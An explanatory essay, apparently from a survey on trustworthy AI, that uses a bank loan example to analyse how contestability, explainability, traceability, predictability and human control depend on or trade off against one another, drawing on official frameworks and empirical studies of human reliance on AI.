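People disagree about whether someone can appeal a decision without an explanation of it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people who cannot understand an algorithm's features and operation cannot meaningfully challenge its decisions, and that the organisation then loses complaints that would have alerted it to a fault. On this view, an applicant who knows only that the bank refused her can object to the refusal but cannot dispute the reasons for it.

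The opposing view is that a person contesting a decision does not need to argue with it if somebody makes a new one from scratch. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella et al., 2020) treats the right to contest as distinct from explainability and looks for ways to evaluate a contested decision when the system behind it is a black box. Methnani and colleagues point out that asking why a system made a decision is not enough, because a contested decision has to be shown to be correct and permissible in its wider context. A reviewer can sometimes show this without knowing how the system reached the decision.

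In exam marking, for example, a student who thinks her essay deserved a higher mark can ask for a second examiner, who reads it without seeing the first mark or the comments. The student needs no explanation of the first mark to do this, and the second examiner may judge more independently without one. If software had given the first mark, its opacity would not matter either.

This works because the essay contains everything the second examiner needs. A loan application is different, because the evidence that the bank's file is wrong may be outside the file. A new officer will see the same missed payment in the credit report and may well refuse the loan again, even if she is independent and careful. The applicant could send statements for all her cards to show that she paid every bill on time, but if she doesn't know that missed payments were the problem, she might send payslips instead.

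The bank could solve this without explaining its formula. It could send every refused applicant a copy of the data it used and invite corrections before the new officer starts. The applicant would then find the card ending in 3307 without learning that it lowered her score by 8 points. She would need the data for her appeal, but not an explanation of the score, though an explanation would help her know where to look if her file had 200 entries rather than two.

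Fresh review is least useful to people who object to the rule itself. If an applicant did miss one payment but thinks the 8-point penalty is too large, any officer who applies the same policy will give her the same answer. She has to know that the penalty exists and how large it is before she can argue that the bank should reduce it.

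## Which properties depend on which

An applicant may or may not need an explanation to appeal, depending on what they object to. Other dependencies between the properties can also vary with what people are trying to do. Official frameworks for trustworthy AI rarely specify such dependencies. They group the terms under headings, and readers can easily mistake these groupings for claims about dependence.

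### How official frameworks group the terms

The EU's High-Level Expert Group put traceability and explainability under transparency, while ISO/IEC 22989 lists explainability and transparency separately. The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, NATO agreed on six in 2021, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) offers a more detailed catalogue for developers and auditors. The table gives each body's headings as published in the year shown.

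| Framework | Explanation | Records of data and decisions | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Transparency | Transparency | Human agency and oversight |
| US Defense Department (2020) | Traceable | Traceable | Governable |
| NATO (2021) | Explainability and traceability | Explainability and traceability | Governability |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Explainability | No heading of its own | Controllability |
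| NIST (2023) | Explainable and interpretable | Accountable and transparent | Safe |
| Poretschkin and colleagues (2023) | Transparency | Transparency, as "auditability" | Autonomy and control |

Only ISO/IEC gives predictability its own heading. The same word can mean different things in different lists. The Defense Department's "traceable" requires auditable data sources and documentation, and it also requires the relevant staff to understand the technology. A bank with perfect logs could reconstruct every refusal and still fail this principle if its officers did not understand the formula.

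Grouping traceability under transparency can affect who does the work and which failures people notice. Suppose a bank assesses itself using the expert group's headings and assigns "transparency" to the department that writes to customers. The department writes excellent refusal letters, and the bank reports that it has largely met the requirement, although its logs do not record which card a missed payment came from. If traceability had its own heading, the bank would have to report that failure separately. Poretschkin and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping auditability within transparency but assessing it separately, against its own criteria.

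Auditors also have difficulty comparing results across frameworks. The expert group lists auditability under accountability, so the same missing audit trail would count against the bank's accountability in one assessment and its transparency in another.

Separate headings have a drawback too. The Defense Department's "governable" covers both detecting unintended behaviour and being able to switch the system off. If the bank treated these separately, one team could build the monitoring display and another the halt switch without anyone checking that the officer at the switch can see the display. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, complained that most international AI standards were still in development and usually addressed only partial aspects, such as explainability or controllability. Anyone assessing the risks of a whole system has to combine these aspects.

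### Five cases of one property without another

No heading can show that a system with one property will have another. Counterexamples can show that it need not.

The loan system without a halt switch is predictable but not controllable. An officer can work out on Monday that it will refuse the applicant on Tuesday, but even a perfect prediction gives the officer no way to intervene. Prediction may still help people avoid the system, since an applicant who foresees a refusal can apply to another bank.

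A car that fails at random is unpredictable, but a passenger with a reliable brake can still control it. Controllability and predictability are only partly independent, however, because the brake itself has to work predictably. If pressing it sometimes stopped the car and sometimes made it accelerate, the passenger would not have control. To control a system, people therefore need to be able to predict how it responds to its controls, but not what it will do otherwise.

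People can sometimes trace an output without being able to explain it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and made cars slow down in the middle of the highway. Suppose a car had saved the camera image, the software version and the label "traffic light". An engineer could trace the slowdown to the moon, and even reproduce it, without knowing why the network labelled the moon a traffic light. But good records would also let her alter the image and run the software again, which can supply part of an explanation, so an output that can be traced rarely stays completely unexplained for long.

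In the reverse case, an officer explains the applicant's score by reading her the calculation over the phone, but the bank then deletes her file, so nobody can trace the decision later. A letter containing the calculation would itself be a record. It would show that the formula counted one missed payment, but not where that entry came from. How traceable an explained decision is therefore depends on what the explanation covers and whether anyone keeps it.

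Finally, a decision can be verifiable but not contestable. The applicant can use her card statements to show that the missed payment is not hers, and a cryptographic proof can show that the bank applied its usual rule. If the bank has no appeals procedure, neither check gets the refusal reversed. Contestability, however, requires some verifiability, because reviewers who cannot check anything may reverse some refusals but cannot tell which ones should be reversed.

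### Whether control requires prediction

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) call predictability "a prerequisite for effective human control" of AI, because people who cannot foresee a malfunction will not intervene in time. Zhou and colleagues quote this claim when they argue that predictability is an essential precondition for control.

Kandul and colleagues tested how well people foresee failures with a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. After playing 30 rounds themselves, 119 students watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings, some by an AI system and some by a human player, and guessed whether each would succeed. The researchers had adjusted the game so that the AI and the human player did about equally well. People usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then descended, while the AI tended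 to come down outside the flags and slide across the ground towards them.

Students who knew which pilot they were watching correctly predicted 66% of the human player's crashes but only 54% of the AI's. For successful landings, the figures were 70% and 62%. Students who were not told who was flying showed a similar gap, so the AI's unfamiliar flying style, not prejudice about AI, probably caused it. On average, the students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI.

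Judging by these figures, students who took over whenever they expected a crash might have missed 46% of the AI's crashes and interrupted 38% of its successful landings. With the human player, they might have missed 34% of crashes and interrupted 30% of successful landings. An overseer who did not realise that the AI was harder to predict would also have no reason to ask for better warnings.

However, nobody in the experiment could take over, so it measured prediction, not control. Whether control requires prediction depends on how much time the controller has. A crash takes seconds and cannot be undone, so a controller who waits to see the outcome is too late. A bank can hold each refusal for a day while an officer checks it, so the officer needs to recognise a wrong refusal but does not have to predict it. Zhou and colleagues count rejecting a system's decisions as part of control, and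 people can reject a decision after the system has made it.

Control may not require explanation even where it requires prediction. As Kandul and colleagues acknowledge, a system's past record may be enough to predict its behavior.

### Whether control requires transparency

Liu and Xu make the stronger claim that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how an AI system makes its decisions. They describe meaningful human control as combining understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. By that definition, nobody can have meaningful control of a system they do not understand, but the definition does not settle whether they could still stop or overrule it.

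One of Liu and Xu's own examples suggests that people can control an AI system without understanding it. If a doctor disputes an AI system's diagnosis, they want her to be able to change it and have the change take effect. She might have information about the patient that the system lacks, and she could correct the diagnosis without knowing how the system reached it. Liu and Xu also propose letting AI systems decide low-risk routine matters by themselves and leaving the final decision to people when the stakes are high. A hospital could enforce that rule even if nobody understood how the system worked.

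Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the demand that AI be "explicable", which he finds in principles published by Microsoft, Google and many others. He agrees that explanations serve human control, meaning people's ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. But he thinks whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision itself and its potential for harm, not on the kind of system that made it. In his view, a refused loan needs an explanation whether software or a person refused it, while a weather forecast does not, even if an explanation might teach meteorologists something.

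Robbins concludes that organisations should not use opaque machine learning for decisions that require explanations. They can still automate these decisions with programs whose considerations people have written down, as in the bank's formula. Like Liu and Xu, he thinks control requires an explanation when a loan is refused. They would make the AI system understandable, while he would keep opaque systems away from the decision.

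The "catch" in his title is his further argument that an explanation helps people judge a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know that, he says, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

This does not seem to follow, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A bank may be sure that it can consider missed payments and must ignore skin colour, but not know whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 4 points or 8. Machine learning could estimate the number from past loans, and an explanation could then help the bank check that the model had not used anything forbidden. People can also recognise a bad consideration that they would never have thought to list, such as using the snow in a photo to identify a wolf.

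Buijsman also thinks that what matters is whether people can explain the final decision, but allows opaque systems a supporting role. For example, the bank could have an officer decide each application from the file while an opaque system flags entries worth checking. If the system flags the missed payment and the officer finds that it belongs to someone else, she can approve the loan and explain why without mentioning the system. The proposal works less well if officers adopt the system's suggestions and think of respectable reasons afterwards, because their explanations would be plausible but not faithful.

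### Having a control and knowing when to use it

These disagreements are easier to settle if we separate the means of intervention from the knowledge a controller needs to use it well. That knowledge depends on what the controller is trying to do.

| What a bank officer wants to do | Means | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all scoring | A halt switch | What the switch does |
| Hold only the refusals that are likely to be wrong | A hold button for each letter | Which refusals are likely to be wrong |
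| Reverse a refusal afterwards | Authority to reopen files | That this refusal was wrong |
| Remove the cause of an error | Access to the data or the formula | Where the error came from |
| Reduce the penalty for everyone | Permission to change the formula | How the change would affect other applicants |

Kandul and colleagues' claim is most convincing when the officer wants to hold selected refusals, which requires her to pick out the likely mistakes in time. Liu and Xu's claim fits best when she wants to remove the cause of an error. Neither claim is true of stopping all scoring, which requires very little knowledge, but doing so is often too disruptive to be the only option.

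Experiments that Buijsman reviews show what can happen when people are free to accept or reject an AI system's answers but don't know when to do so. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They could then change their own answer, and they earned more for being right. But when they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people who had no AI system.

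Too much reliance can be as harmful as too little. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Those given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they trusted the better system to do the work.

Buijsman uses these results against philosophers who argue that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. The results show that a system's accuracy can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the people who use it, but not that explanations would have helped. Other experiments have found that explanations can make people accept more wrong advice, and Buijsman concedes that the explanations currently available usually don't give people what they need to rely on a system appropriately. The recruiters and the review readers needed to know when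 the system was likely to be wrong, and a warning about unreliable cases might have been more informative than an account of how it worked.

### Explainability's effects on other qualities

The most systematic attempt to list what explainability does to other properties comes from software engineering. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines and recorded every quality of a system that explainability might improve or harm. They then discussed the list with seven requirements engineers, who specialise in working out what a system has to do. The final catalogue contains 57 qualities, each with a plus, a minus or both. These are the ones most relevant here:

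| Quality | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Positive | People can better judge when the system might make a mistake |
| Verifiability | Positive | Users can assess whether a prediction is accurate |
| Auditability | Positive | Inspectors can find mistakes and examine how the system works |
| User control | Positive | People feel more in control and can decide whether to accept an output |
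| Safety | Both | Explanations can help meet safety standards but may distract people in critical situations |
| Security | Both | Users understand the system's protections better, but so do attackers |
| Adaptability | Negative | A change to the system may require a change to its explanations |
| Efficiency | Negative | Producing explanations can use computing power |

The catalogue is useful as a checklist of possible effects, but a plus in it is not evidence that explanations reliably help. A plus shows the direction of an effect but not its size, or whether researchers measured the effect or only argued for it. The reviewers' close agreement on which papers to include does not show that the papers were right. The entry for user control also rests largely on people's *sense* of control. An officer might feel more in control after reading why the system refused an applicant, even if she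 has no way to hold back the refusal letter.

Some later papers stress that the effects depend on design. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022) notes that explanations can make a system easier to use or overwhelm people with information, depending on what the developers decide. It also says that explanations can affect all 57 qualities positively or negatively, although the catalogue lists only one of these effects for most of them. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), other researchers have found that explanations may improve trust and efficiency, but that overly complicated explanations can harm both.

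Such effects are also hard to measure while researchers disagree about what explainability is. Bohlender and Köhl define it relative to a subject and an audience. Chazette and colleagues add the context, so a system might be explainable to an engineer at her desk but not to a driver in heavy traffic. Averaging results from these two situations would not give an accurate description of either. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still lists the lack of a definitive, operational definition among the field's main challenges.

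### Trade-offs between the properties

Chazette and colleagues use lending software to show how explanations can make a system harder to adapt. If lending rules change, the developers may also have to change the part that explains decisions. Suppose the bank lowers its approval threshold from 60 to 56 but forgets to update its letters. A refused applicant would still read that she needed 60 points, so the explanation would no longer be faithful. A bank that provides more explanations has more to revise whenever it changes how the system decides.

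Predictability can conflict more directly with directability. If the bank fixes its formula for a year and forbids exceptions, anyone with the right data can predict its decisions. But an officer who notices that a credit bureau is mixing up people's files cannot send the affected applications to a colleague. If the bank lets her do this, an applicant with 56 points can no longer be sure of the result, because it may depend on what the officer decides.

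There can also be a trade-off between predictability and performance. Kandul and colleagues warn that if making a system more predictable reduces its performance, people will be tempted to accept less predictability. How much performance is worth giving up depends on the cost of failure. Compare the fog car, which succeeds on 60% of journeys, with a car that succeeds on 75% but fails at random. Let a successful journey be worth 1, staying at home 0 and a failed journey −c. A passenger who uses the first car only in clear weather gets an average of 0.6 per day. The second car, used every day, gives

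0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × c

which is less than 0.6 whenever c is greater than 0.6. If a failure costs more than 60% of what a success is worth, the less successful car is the better choice, provided the passenger can tell when there will be fog.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability involves a similar trade-off. Steimers and Schneider recommend models simple enough for people to inspect, because engineers can then remove features with no causal connection to the result, but they add that such models are often less accurate. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. A developer therefore has reason to try a simple model on the task before assuming that an opaque one will do better.

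Giving a system more judgement may also reduce people's control over it. Some researchers have proposed building moral reasoning into AI systems so that they avoid harm even in situations their designers did not foresee. Van de Poel, in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that this may well produce more unintended consequences and leave people with less control. A loan system that could make exceptions on compassionate grounds might treat some applicants better than the formula does, but loan officers would find its decisions harder to predict.

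Designers can limit some of these conflicts by deciding in advance where a system will follow fixed rules and where people can redirect it. Steimers and Schneider suggest that a system prompt a person to check its output when its uncertainty is high. The bank could similarly announce that it approves everyone who scores 60 or more, refuses everyone below 50, and sends the rest to an officer. An applicant with 56 points could not predict the decision, but she would know beforehand that an officer would make it.
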